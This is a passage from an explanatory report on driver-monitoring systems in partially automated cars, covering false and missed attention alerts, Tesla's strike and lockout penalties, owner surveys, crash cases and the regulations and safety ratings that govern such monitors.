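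Still, there is good reason to expect a larger share of drowsiness alerts than distraction alerts to be false, because drowsiness is much rarer. Cox and colleagues cite a large recording study by Dingus and colleagues, in which drivers were visibly drowsy in less than 2% of ordinary driving segments and visibly distracted in nearly 52%. If a monitor caught 95% of cases of each condition and wrongly flagged 1% of other segments, as in the earlier base-rate example, about 34% of its drowsiness alerts would be false, compared with about 1% of its distraction alerts.

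The survey also found that only 9% of users could recall the system failing to alert them when it should have. This is weak evidence that the system rarely misses anything, since a distracted driver is unlikely to notice a missing alert.

Subaru emailed a survey to 200,000 owners, and 1.7% completed it. More than two thirds of the respondents were over 60. Older drivers are distracted less often, so they probably get fewer alerts, but a higher share of false ones. Owners with strong feelings about the system, good or bad, may also have been more likely to reply.

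### Good warnings can still be annoying

Drivers may dislike a monitor even when they think its warnings are right. In *TriDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 people drove their own cars with two monitors, without knowing which was which. One was the standard monitor in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The other was the researchers' own, which also takes the road and the car's movements into account. For example, it might allow a glance at a phone at a red light but warn the driver if the light turned green.

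Drivers rated how appropriate the warnings were on a scale of 1 to 7, giving the new monitor an average of 5.3 and openpilot 3.5. They also found the new monitor's warnings better timed but more annoying. Seven drivers preferred the new monitor, four preferred openpilot's and three had no preference.

None of the four who preferred openpilot's monitor rated its warnings as more appropriate than the new monitor's, and three rated them as less appropriate. But of these four, the three who rated both monitors for annoyance all found the new one more annoying. A company that judged its monitor by customers' preferences could end up with one that fails to warn drivers when it should. This is a tiny study by the monitor's developers, with only 8.4 hours of recordings, and it tested warnings without penalties.

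### What owners call a lockout

The most direct evidence on penalties comes from *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), a 2021 survey of 604 regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Only Super Cruise and Autopilot had lockouts. 44% of Super Cruise users and 39% of Autopilot users said their system had at some point shut off while they were driving and would not come back on.

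Many drivers blamed themselves for their lockouts, citing distraction or having their hands off the wheel. But nine Autopilot users said the sensors had failed to detect their hands on the wheel. That is about one in nine of the Autopilot users who reported a lockout, or one in five of those who said they knew the reason for it.

No other survey seems to come closer to a rate of false strikes, but the figure could be too high, because nobody checked the nine accounts and drivers can hold the wheel without paying attention. It could also be too low, since some drivers may not realize that the sensor missed their hands, as may have happened in several of the lockouts that IIHS and MIT filmed. The survey counted people rather than lockouts, and it took place when Tesla's monitor still relied heavily on steering force.

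Another 20 respondents described events that Mueller and colleagues did not count as lockouts for misuse. Seven had switched the system off themselves by steering or pressing the accelerator, and seven blamed bad weather. The others mentioned roads the system couldn't handle, lost connections and, in one case, sun glare on the camera that watches the driver. The glare case may belong with the nine, because glare on the camera could cause the system to lock out a driver who was watching the road.

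Most of the other 19 had probably not been penalized. If they believed the car was punishing them, they experienced a false strike that would not appear in any company's records. A clear message explaining why the system had switched off would prevent this, but a more accurate monitor would not.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners, who tended to believe that their system kept helping when they steered gently within the lane, although the Tesla and General Motors systems stop. Owners of those cars were also less willing than other owners to steer or put their hands on the wheel when a video showed a hazard ahead. Mueller suggested that having to reactivate the system repeatedly may discourage drivers from stepping in. If so, even an ordinary switch-off can act as a small penalty for supervising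 the system.

### Support for lockouts among people who have had one

Owners mostly approved of reminders and lockouts, but found lockouts much more annoying. Depending on the system, 18% to 22% of users who had received reminders found them at least somewhat annoying, compared with 54% for lockouts.

After the researchers explained what lockouts are for, 45% of Super Cruise users and 43% of Autopilot users called them extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention. Among those who reported having had a lockout, the figures were 39% and 32%. The overall figures include these people, so they understate the difference. Subtracting them shows that about half of the users who had never had a lockout called lockouts extremely helpful.

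Losing access may have made people dislike lockouts. Or perhaps people who like to use their phones in the car both get more lockouts and dislike them more. Each person took the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes these answers as "broad acceptance" of reminders and lockouts. However, the researchers asked how safe people felt knowing that the system was designed to stop drivers from using it when they were not paying attention. Someone could approve of a lockout that works as designed and still object to one that sometimes locks out attentive drivers.

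Drivers reported that reminders had mixed effects on their behaviour. Among Autopilot users who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 36% said they now did such things less often, but 19% said they did them more. A few users of each system said they had found ways to stop the reminders so they could carry on doing other things.

### Watching a car that makes mistakes

Interviews with Tesla drivers help explain why a monitor may have less influence on attention than the car itself. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users, most of whom had both systems, between February and June 2022. The interviews took place before the cabin camera became Tesla's main monitor, so they describe an earlier monitoring system.

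Seventy-three people said that Autopilot made driving less work, while 25 said that FSD Beta made it more work. Several compared supervising FSD Beta to minding a child or a learner driver. Forty-six described becoming complacent with Autopilot and taking their eyes off the road, but the researchers found no evidence of this with FSD Beta. Hands-free driving, sometimes done by fooling the steering sensor, came up in 21 interviews about Autopilot and two about FSD Beta.

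Drivers attributed their extra care to the car's mistakes. One said he couldn't look away from FSD Beta "even for a half second". But Autopilot was mainly for motorways, while FSD Beta also drove in cities, and the two systems had different penalties. In early 2022, drivers could lose FSD Beta for months after five strikes, and some of their caution may have come from that threat. None of the study's 15 categories of answers concerns strikes or lockouts, so the interviews cannot show how much the threat mattered.

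One interviewee called the hands-on-wheel check "very clumsy" and said he would rather share the road with an attentive driver whose hands were off the wheel than with one who held the wheel while reading email. Another complained that it was easy to push too hard while trying to satisfy the sensor, and that this switched the automation off without warning. A mistaken reminder could therefore cause an unplanned takeover. A third admitted to nodding off, which the car did not detect because his hands were on the wheel.

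Nordhoff and colleagues nevertheless suggested discouraging misuse by switching the system off for a fixed period. Their own interviews give reason for caution, because a lockout based on steering force would not have penalized the sleeping driver.

By 2024, Tesla's system made fewer mistakes, but drivers still described a similar pattern. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. One reported being more alert after an unexpected manoeuvre, and another watched more closely after the car got too close to slowing traffic. A third driver had to relearn what the car could do after each software update to rebuild trust in it. Attention faded on long, uneventful drives, and one driver said he had briefly fallen asleep.

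These are a few people's recollections, but they fit the simulator experiment in which drivers who were accustomed to frequent takeovers reacted faster to a failure. As the software improves, drivers will get fewer reminders of this kind, and the monitor will have to do more to keep them attentive.

One interviewee described supervising the car as having "almost 2 sets of drivers", because he had to watch both the traffic and what the car was doing. This can include checking the car's display to see what the software has detected. A gaze monitor could easily misclassify this as distraction, although none of the 17 interviewees is reported to have received a strike for it.

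### Three meanings of trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for different things. A driver may trust the driving system to steer safely, the monitor to recognize attention, or the company to impose penalties fairly. The test-track ratings measured trust in the driving system, so they cannot show whether false reminders damaged trust in the monitor.

Patibandla and Greer (2025), in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems*, are among the few to ask about the monitor directly. They described a system that would track drivers' eyes, posture, hands and breath alcohol. The 115 respondents rated their trust in its accuracy at 3.03 out of 5 on average. About 30% would accept a 10% rate of false positives for drunk driving, while 24% would accept none. Respondents who trusted the system more also tolerated more errors.

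Most respondents probably didn't work out what a 10% rate of false accusations would mean. If it applied to every trip, a sober person who drove twice a day would be falsely accused about once every five days. The survey was also about a hypothetical system, and more than half of the respondents had a master's degree or doctorate.

| Study | People | Driving system | Monitor | Fairness of penalties |
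|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhoff and colleagues | 103 | Trust, workload and stress | Opinions of the steering check | Not covered |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 17 | Trust and alertness | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mueller and colleagues | 604 | Comfort with letting the car drive unwatched | Annoyance and helpfulness of reminders | Annoyance and helpfulness of lockouts only |
| Cox and colleagues | 3,475 | Not covered | Accuracy, timing and perceived errors | No penalties |
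| Wang and colleagues | 14 | Not covered | Appropriateness, timing and annoyance | No penalties |
| Patibandla and Greer | 115 | Not covered | Trust in accuracy | Tolerance for false positives only |

Researchers have hardly measured whether supervisors think the penalties are fair, and opinions of the car or the monitor are a poor guide to this. A Tesla owner may trust both completely and still resent losing the feature for a week because of strikes that another driver received in the same car. Another driver may distrust the software but consider lockouts entirely fair.

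An ordinary survey could ask people who have been locked out whether they thought they deserved it, whether the car told them the reason and whether they had any way to object. Mueller and colleagues do not report whether the nine Autopilot users who blamed the sensor thought worse of lockouts than the users who blamed themselves. Nine people are too few for a firm answer, but a larger survey could make that comparison.

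## Case reports of supervisors blamed for what the machine did

The nine Autopilot users who told IIHS that the sensor had missed their hands gave only brief reasons. Other owners have described their strikes online in much more detail, including the road, the light and where they were looking. These accounts can show that a failure happens and suggest how, but not how often, because a driver who feels wronged is more likely to write about a strike than a driver who was texting. None of the accounts below includes cabin camera footage, so they rely mainly on the driver's word.

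### Strikes that drivers disputed

In Dong Knows Tech's *Model Y 2025 Road Trip Through Death Valley*, technology journalist Dong Ngo describes getting four strikes on a January 2025 round trip between the San Francisco Bay Area and Las Vegas. *Driver Monitoring in 10.5*, a November 2021 thread on an owners' forum, contains several complaints from users of the early beta. Fritz Hasler, a retired NASA scientist, writes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving Beta* that he and his wife got five strikes in 206 days and lost access to Full Self-Driving.

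| Strikes | The driver's account | Likely type | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Knows Tech, first | Pulled out a phone to photograph the warnings | Deserved under the rule | Ngo's own admission |
| Second | Hands on the wheel, eyes ahead, squinting into low sun | Measurement error | Ngo's word |
| Third and fourth | Attentive as the car slowed for a sharp turn | Measurement or attribution error | The same situation twice |
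| Forum, three strikes | Looking straight ahead, perhaps with sun glare | Measurement error | Same road, direction and time of day |
| Forum, one strike | Holding the wheel and watching the road | Measurement error | Driver saved clips and asked Tesla to check them |
| Forum, one strike | Watching the road with a "lazy" right eye | Measurement error | Monitor seemed to respond to that eye |
| Forum, one strike | Adjusting the karaoke for the children | Deserved | Driver's own admission |
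| Hasler and his wife, five strikes | His eyes were on the road, but he failed the steering check | Measurement error, at least for some | Hasler's word |

The three strikes on one stretch of road are the most convincing case. They came within about a week and led to a two-week suspension. There is no obvious reason for a driver's attention to fail repeatedly at the same place and hour, although a dull stretch of road could have that effect. The driver could have tested the glare theory by taking the same road at another time of day.

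Ngo's first two strikes show how a mistaken warning can lead to a deserved strike. The warnings appeared on the centre screen, and when he looked there to read them, he got more. Eventually he took out his phone to photograph them and got a strike. After that he stopped looking at the screen and pressed on the wheel whenever he heard a beep, but he got a second. He may have missed a written instruction, or the camera may have misread his squinting. A reader replied that they had driven thousands of miles without a strike and that looking back at the road had always been enough.

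Hasler objected to the rule as much as to the sensor. He thought it unfair that he had to both apply the right steering force and look in the right place, when the camera was the better measure. He also wrote that the car never indicated when or why he had received a strike, so he had to guess what to avoid. His five strikes were spread over months, and today's decay window would probably have prevented the suspension.

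Some drivers complained of strikes for reasons other than looking away. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Is Resetting FSD Beta Strikes With Beta 10.69.25.2* reports that several users complained of strikes because the car had detected weights on the steering wheel, which some drivers use to fool the monitor. If there were no weights, these strikes were measurement errors that wrongly implied cheating. A commenter on *Tesla resets strikes with FSD Beta 10.69.1* lost the feature for a trip after briefly exceeding 85 mph and did not understand why, because the release notes mentioned only ignored warnings. Hasler had worked out that speeding counted, so this strike was probably correct under a rule that Tesla had explained badly.

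Lee (2024), in *A Tesla Model Y put me in the self-driving penalty box*, describes being locked out of the self-driving software in his third hour of testing it around San Francisco. He still thought that monitoring drivers this way might be necessary.

### Strikes after the car itself failed

None of these accounts shows that a driver got a strike because the driving software failed or suddenly handed over control. Ngo's third and fourth strikes come closest. Both times, the car slowed sharply before a tight turn off a fast road, showed repeated warnings and then issued a strike. Ngo suspected that the software had trouble with such turns. If the software was failing and the car recorded this as his inattention, the strikes were attribution errors.

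But a driver who reaches a junction also looks left and right, and the camera may have treated this as distraction, as one did in What Car?'s test, which would be a measurement error. A log of what caused each warning and when the software asked for a takeover would distinguish the two.

Two drivers in the forum thread reported clearer failures by the car but no confirmed strike. One got an urgent takeover alert when the software malfunctioned and switched off, and planned to check whether this counted as a strike. The other driver's car wrongly indicated that it had arrived, alerted the driver to take over immediately and disengaged. This was probably a fault rather than a strike, because the automation became available again after about a mile, and a strike would have kept it off for the rest of the drive.

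Owners may struggle to tell whether they lost access because of their own driving or a system fault. InsideEVs reports that subscribers occasionally lose access because of camera calibration errors or software glitches. The suspension notice Tesla showed one owner in October 2025 referred only to "recent driving data" and gave a date for the feature's return. The lack of a documented attribution error is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

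Cases of drivers blamed for the software's behaviour are easier to find outside the strike system. InsideEVs reports that police ticketed a tester after the car rolled through a stop sign in front of a patrol car. The ticket was legally correct, because the driver is responsible for what the car does, but it is weak evidence of whether he was watching the road.

A complaint filed with NHTSA (2026) is closer to an attribution error. The owner of a new Model Y wrote that Full Self-Driving followed other cars too closely and that Tesla's own Safety Score, a rating of driving behaviour, flagged this as tailgating. The owner had no setting to increase the minimum distance. If these flags lower the driver's score, Tesla is marking drivers down for how closely its own software follows other cars. But the complaint is one owner's account, and the owner does not report a lower score or any other penalty.

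A driver who intervenes late may also get the blame for the whole crash. After a Cybertruck crash, some Tesla supporters stressed that the driver had switched the software off four seconds before impact. Electrek replied that she was in control only because the software was already failing. A record of who was driving at impact would be accurate here, but it would mislead an investigator who didn't also have a record of the preceding seconds.

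### Switching off to use a phone

Penalties can also lead careless drivers to stop using the system that watches them. On an earnings call in January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers switch to manual to check messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them" (Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced*). He said they then steered with their knees, which was "significantly less safe" than leaving the software on.

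This is the company's clearest statement of the effect, but Musk was talking about alerts rather than strikes. TeslaMagz's *Tesla shortens Autopilot strike forgiveness* attributes the behaviour to fear of strikes, and gives this as Tesla's reason for halving the decay window in 2025. But it does not quote Tesla, and it wrongly claims that drivers would now need more than one strike a day to lose the feature. Five strikes three days apart are enough, because each new strike restarts the decay window.

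Neither source gives any figures. Hasler's account offers a little support, because his suspension had a similar effect. It returned him to ordinary Autosteer, where he could look at his phone for more than 15 seconds without a warning. With Full Self-Driving he could not look at the screen long enough to change the radio station. (Tesla now suspends both features together.)

Even if Musk is right that some drivers switch the software off to text, a strict monitor may still be worthwhile. Suppose using a phone while driving manually is three times as dangerous as using it with the software on. If phone use with the software on counts as one unit of risk, each driver who switches the software off to text adds two units, and each driver who puts the phone away removes one. A strict monitor then reduces the total risk if it gets more than two drivers to put the phone away for every one who switches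 the software off. Tesla could estimate this from its cabin cameras if they record phone use in both modes, but no such comparison appears to be public.

A more direct remedy would be to monitor drivers in manual mode too, as Subaru's system does, so that they couldn't avoid the monitor by switching off the automation. Tesla has instead relaxed its monitoring. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* describes a 2025 release that made it less sensitive in cars with newer hardware. When an owner asked Musk in December 2025 whether the latest version allowed longer phone use, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that texting at the wheel is illegal almost everywhere in the US and that Tesla instructs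 drivers in a manual not to use phones with Autopilot on.

### Sleeping drivers the monitor missed

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. If so, the driver-monitoring system failed to wake him or stop the car in time.

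Other cases ended without a crash. In July, a family in British Columbia filmed a Tesla driver who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h, with two sleeping children in the car. In November, police in Ottawa stopped another driver whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*). NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026 (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*).

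Like the complaints about strikes, these videos can't show how often the monitor fails, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers it woke. The clips also rarely show which system was running, as Carscoops noted about one of them, and some people may be pretending to be asleep. But together the cases are good evidence that serious misses happen.

Electrek's *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* attributes the British Columbia case to the driver's large sunglasses. According to the article, the camera could not see the driver's eyes, so the car relied instead on steering force, which a slumped body or resting arm can supply. This is plausible but unproven. Electrek cites a passage in Tesla's manual that says camera monitoring does not work with sunglasses, but the 2026 manual says it does. Sunglasses are also unlikely to explain a crash at midnight.

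Still, drivers have reported for years that hiding their eyes reduces alerts. One owner in the 2021 thread got no alerts with polarized glasses on, but got them almost immediately without the glasses. Other drivers cover the camera, and Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* mentions a folded banknote. Covering the camera does not always work. When Ngo tried it with chewing gum, the car switched the feature off within minutes, without issuing a strike.

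Loosening a monitor to spare attentive drivers can make such misses worse. The simplest way to loosen it is to delay the first alert, so that drivers aren't warned about harmless glances. But the extra delay is dangerous if the driver is asleep. Teslarati's tester once scrolled on a phone for 80 seconds without an alert, and a car at 100 km/h covers 2.2 km in that time.

The other way is to assume drivers are paying attention when the camera can't see their eyes. Suppose people drive for 10,000 hours in dark glasses, and a driver falls asleep during one of those hours. A monitor that makes this assumption flags no one, so it misses the sleeper. Treating hidden eyes as inattention would catch the sleeper but also wrongly flag drivers in the other 9,999 hours.

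A better compromise is to withhold the strike but still require a response, such as pressing a button when a sound plays. This would catch a sleeping driver and take an attentive one only a second, but it would miss someone reading email. A more accurate camera could reduce both false alerts and missed distraction. The same software can make both errors. In the 2021 thread, some owners complained of alerts while their eyes were on the road, but another ate a whole takeaway with both hands and got no "pay attention" warning.

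Tesla has also encouraged tired drivers to use the automation. From 2025, some cars that detected signs of drowsiness displayed a message suggesting that the driver stay focused with Full Self-Driving. Tanya Topka, who headed NHTSA's defects office, told Tesla that this could encourage people to use the system when they were unable to supervise it. She also asked whether the function was connected to the company's public promises of fewer attention reminders.

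### Delivery drivers and other people's mistakes

In other jobs, a false accusation can have much worse consequences than losing a feature for a week. From 2021, Amazon's delivery contractors in the US used Netradyne cameras that watch both the road and the driver. These drivers are monitored workers rather than supervisors of AI, but the cameras can make the same kinds of error as a driver monitor. Gurley (2021), in *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make*, reported drivers' complaints that the system penalized them when another car cut in front of them. It also flagged them for looking at a side mirror. Bad scores could cost them bonuses.

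The first complaint describes an attribution error. The camera correctly detects that the van is too close to the car ahead, but the other motorist caused this by moving into the lane. The footage would often settle the dispute by showing the car entering. Treating a glance at a mirror as distraction, by contrast, is a measurement error, because checking mirrors is part of driving safely.

Amazon said that accidents fell by 48% in a pilot of the cameras. The drivers' complaints could still be right even if the cameras caused the entire drop. Some drivers told Gurley that they covered the camera, which prevented mistaken charges but also left their employer without any warning of real danger.

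### The driver in Uber's fatal test crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed a safety driver to watch it and intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed what happened:

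1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognized that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency action for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms.
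3. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone and had only just looked up.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The attempt to avoid needless braking delayed the response to real danger, as loosening a driver monitor does.

Investigators found that the safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive, and they named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But they also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of safety drivers and its failure to counter complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely checked the footage from the camera facing the driver.

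In 2019, prosecutors in another Arizona county found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This case differs from a false strike because the charge against the driver had a factual basis. But the charge covered only one cause of the death, and only she was prosecuted, although Uber and its software had also contributed to it. A monitor that alerted the driver during the trip might have helped Herzberg. Uber's recording was useful mainly for showing afterwards where the driver had been looking.

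### Air traffic controllers and the error detector

US air traffic controllers worked under automatic error detection long before driver monitors existed. From the 1980s, computers at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic flagged aircraft that came closer together than the rules allowed. Controllers called the system "the snitch". A flag could lead to an investigation, retraining and a mark on the controller's record, although the system was not AI and the controllers were supervising aircraft rather than software.

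The computer measured only the distance between aircraft, so an investigator still had to decide whether the controller had given a bad instruction or the pilot had failed to follow a good one. This review helped protect controllers from being blamed for pilots' mistakes, but it also gave managers a way to hide controllers' mistakes. An extra review protects people from wrongful blame only if the reviewers have no stake in the outcome. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that managers at the Dallas–Fort Worth approach facility had misclassified 62 controller errors as pilot errors or non-events.

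In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began introducing a confidential programme that let air traffic controllers report safety problems, including their own mistakes, without punishment in most cases, though not for gross negligence or crimes. Recorded controller errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed much of the increase to better reporting, as one would expect if fear of punishment had kept people quiet.

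The old detector provided a check on this explanation because its count did not depend on anyone's willingness to report. The inspector general's 2013 audit, *FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation Are Limited by Data Collection and Implementation Challenges*, found that errors at the centres with automatic detection had also risen by 39%, from 353 to 489. Better reporting therefore probably explained only part of the national increase. These figures cannot show whether removing the threat of punishment made controllers less careful, since traffic, staffing and training also affect errors.

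## What regulations and safety ratings require of monitors and lockouts

The FAA ran the detector that flagged controllers' errors and decided what happened to those controllers. Carmakers have similar power over drivers, but regulators require some warnings and lockouts, and safety-rating organisations reward others. Most of these rules set how quickly a monitor must catch an inattentive driver. They do little to limit mistaken warnings and apparently nothing to limit extra penalties such as Tesla's week-long suspension.

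### What triggers warnings and lockouts

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that the EU and many other countries apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Under the original version, in force since September 2024, a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must respond to a driver who looks away in these steps:

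1. After 5 seconds at most, it tells the driver to look at the road.
2. Within another 3 seconds, it repeats the request more forcefully, with a sound or vibration.
3. Within 5 seconds of that, it tells the driver to take over the steering.
4. No later than 10 seconds after step 2, it begins to bring itself to a stop.

The stop therefore begins at most 18 seconds after the driver looks away, by which time a car at 100 km/h has covered 500 metres. Companies may act sooner or skip steps. A driver who lets go of the wheel must also get a request after 5 seconds, or after up to 10 seconds if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

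The UN regulation requires a lockout only if prolonged inattention leads to more than one of these emergency stops. The driver then can't use the system until the car is restarted. Tesla's US rule is stricter, since ignoring one series of warnings ends access for the rest of the drive. The UN regulation sets a minimum, and its main text doesn't limit how long a company may withhold the feature or prevent it from adding up violations over several trips.

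Countries have amended the regulation twice. The first set of amendments became binding in September 2025 (United Nations (2025)). It allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip asking the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The second set, adopted in June 2026, extends car-initiated manoeuvres beyond motorways and strengthens driver monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026)). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* also lists a compromise proposal that Japan and the UK made on the lockout rule in September 2024, so later versions may set different conditions.

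The EU's separate rule on distraction warnings, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (European Commission, 2023), took effect in July 2024. It requires a system that detects when a driver has looked away for too long and warns them, but it does not require a lockout. In 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rule by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*).

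In July 2026, China issued a mandatory standard for driver assistance that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026). An earlier draft required monitoring of the driver's hands and gaze, and a lockout of at least 30 minutes after repeated lapses or an emergency manoeuvre caused by inattention (China Services Info's *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*). These details may have changed in the final version.

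On a six-hour drive, a 30-minute lockout is much milder than one that lasts until the next start. But a driver can easily end the UN rule's lockout by pulling over and restarting the car, which doesn't work with the 30-minute one. Being able to restart weakens the deterrent for a distracted driver, but it also lets a driver whom the monitor has wrongly flagged recover the feature quickly.

The two rating programmes are voluntary. In IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a car gets full marks for reminders if it alerts an inattentive driver in two ways, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. It must also add a third kind of alert or start slowing down within 20 seconds. Full marks for emergency measures require a slowdown, an emergency call and a lockout until the car restarts.

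IIHS wants the lockout to begin only after the driver has resumed control. This avoids the problem in the CD-changing experiment, where the car handed back the steering while drivers were looking away. A car without a lockout can still rate "good" overall, because it loses only five points if it has the other two emergency measures, and it can lose up to nine and keep that rating.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, uses tighter limits. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) counts a single glance away of 3 to 4 seconds as a long distraction, and glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period as a short distraction. The protocol offers 25 points for driver monitoring, none of them for a lockout.

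### How the tests treat false warnings

The table compares the three texts that describe their checks in most detail:

| Text | Checks for missed inattention | Checks for false warnings | Driver's right to contest a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, main text | Latest permitted time for each warning | No limit | None |
| IIHS | Test drivers look down, let go of the wheel and try to fool the monitor | None | None |
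| Euro NCAP | Spot checks of glances, phone use and closed eyes | Test drivers note irrelevant warnings on public roads | Does not score lockouts |

The IIHS driver-monitoring tests measure how well a monitor catches inattention, but not how often it warns attentive drivers. A car could pass all eight by starting a warning every five seconds, whatever the driver was doing, so nothing in the tests discourages a company from making its monitor too sensitive. IIHS also runs each test three times and uses the worst result, which favours sensitivity. A monitor with a 90% chance of catching a particular lapse would pass all three runs only 73% of the time.

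The tests also leave out some of the conditions in which drivers complain of false strikes. IIHS tests in daylight and on straight roads. If the car is heading towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. Test drivers don't wear sunglasses when the test involves tracking their eyes, and they adjust the seat and wheel so that the camera can see them. These conditions allow a fair comparison of how well cars detect inattention, but they can't show whether a camera will misread a short driver or one squinting into a sunset. IIHS also doesn't test the lockout itself, but asks the manufacturer whether the car has one.

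Euro NCAP requires much broader evidence. Companies must show that their monitors work for drivers aged about 16 to 80, of all skin tones and with a wide range of heights, eye shapes and beards. Laboratories then check a sample of the claims, with the test driver wearing a randomly chosen accessory that may obscure the face. But under the protocol's general requirements, companies have to report only the *true positive rate*, the share of real lapses that the monitor detects, which would be 100% even for a monitor that warned every driver constantly.

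The road drives partly make up for this. According to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), test drivers record irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw points if a feature causes serious problems with driver acceptance. This gives companies a reason to avoid false warnings, although the penalty depends on a judgement of what is serious. A few test drives are also unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one driver in 50.

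There is little sign that regulators have measured the effects of their rules. When a UN working group discussed the latest amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the task force answered that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. The chair said the working group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

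### The case for firm lockouts

Regulators have good reasons to worry more about missing a driver's inattention than about false warnings. An undetected lapse can kill someone outside the car who never agreed to the risk. Better automation may also need a firmer monitor, because UNECE and ETSC both expect that drivers will supervise it less. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, Frank Mütze, the group's automation specialist, points out that the driver remains fully legally responsible for whatever the car does.

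A lockout takes away partial automation, which IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* calls a convenience feature. It states that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. If so, a mistaken lockout is unfair but doesn't put the driver in more danger, provided that the handover itself is safe. The early ratings also suggest that weak monitors were a more common problem than mistaken lockouts. Of the first 14 systems that IIHS rated, 11 were poor, two marginal and one acceptable (CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024)).

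The lockouts in the UN and IIHS texts are also mild. They follow a long series of warnings and end when the car restarts. A monitor would usually have to misread an attentive driver repeatedly to trigger one, and the driver would then lose the feature for part of one trip. Most of the unfairness drivers describe comes from rules that companies add, such as counting strikes across trips or charging one driver's strikes to another. Regulators could therefore keep the required lockouts and still demand better evidence before a company imposes a longer penalty.

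The argument for ever-shorter time limits is weaker. Mütze, ETSC's specialist, argued in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024) that cars should respond to distraction sooner than the draft UN rule required. Earlier warnings would catch more dangerous glances, but they would also bring many more reminders, as the two-second limit did on the test track. Stricter gaze limits also can't catch a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. ETSC's *Briefing* stresses that looking ahead doesn't prove mental engagement, and UNECE acknowledges that current monitors cannot assess it directly.

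### Remedies for a misread driver

Requiring confirmation from a second sensor before the car records a strike can reduce measurement errors. The UN rule permits a limited version of this by letting a car delay asking the driver to hold the wheel if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. None of the three texts in the table requires confirmation from a second sensor before a lockout.

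If drivers got a strike only when their hands were off the wheel and their eyes were off the road, a driver who held the wheel while reading a phone would never get one. A second camera at a different angle would be a better check on the first than a wheel sensor, because it also measures gaze. But it would add to the price of the car and film more of the cabin, and low sun might still blind both cameras at once.

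Cars also need a sensible response when the monitor can't see the driver at all. The three texts differ considerably on this:

- Under the UN rule, a car that temporarily can't judge the driver's gaze must not leave its lane.
- Euro NCAP lets a monitor stop working if the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a hat, for example, but the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds.
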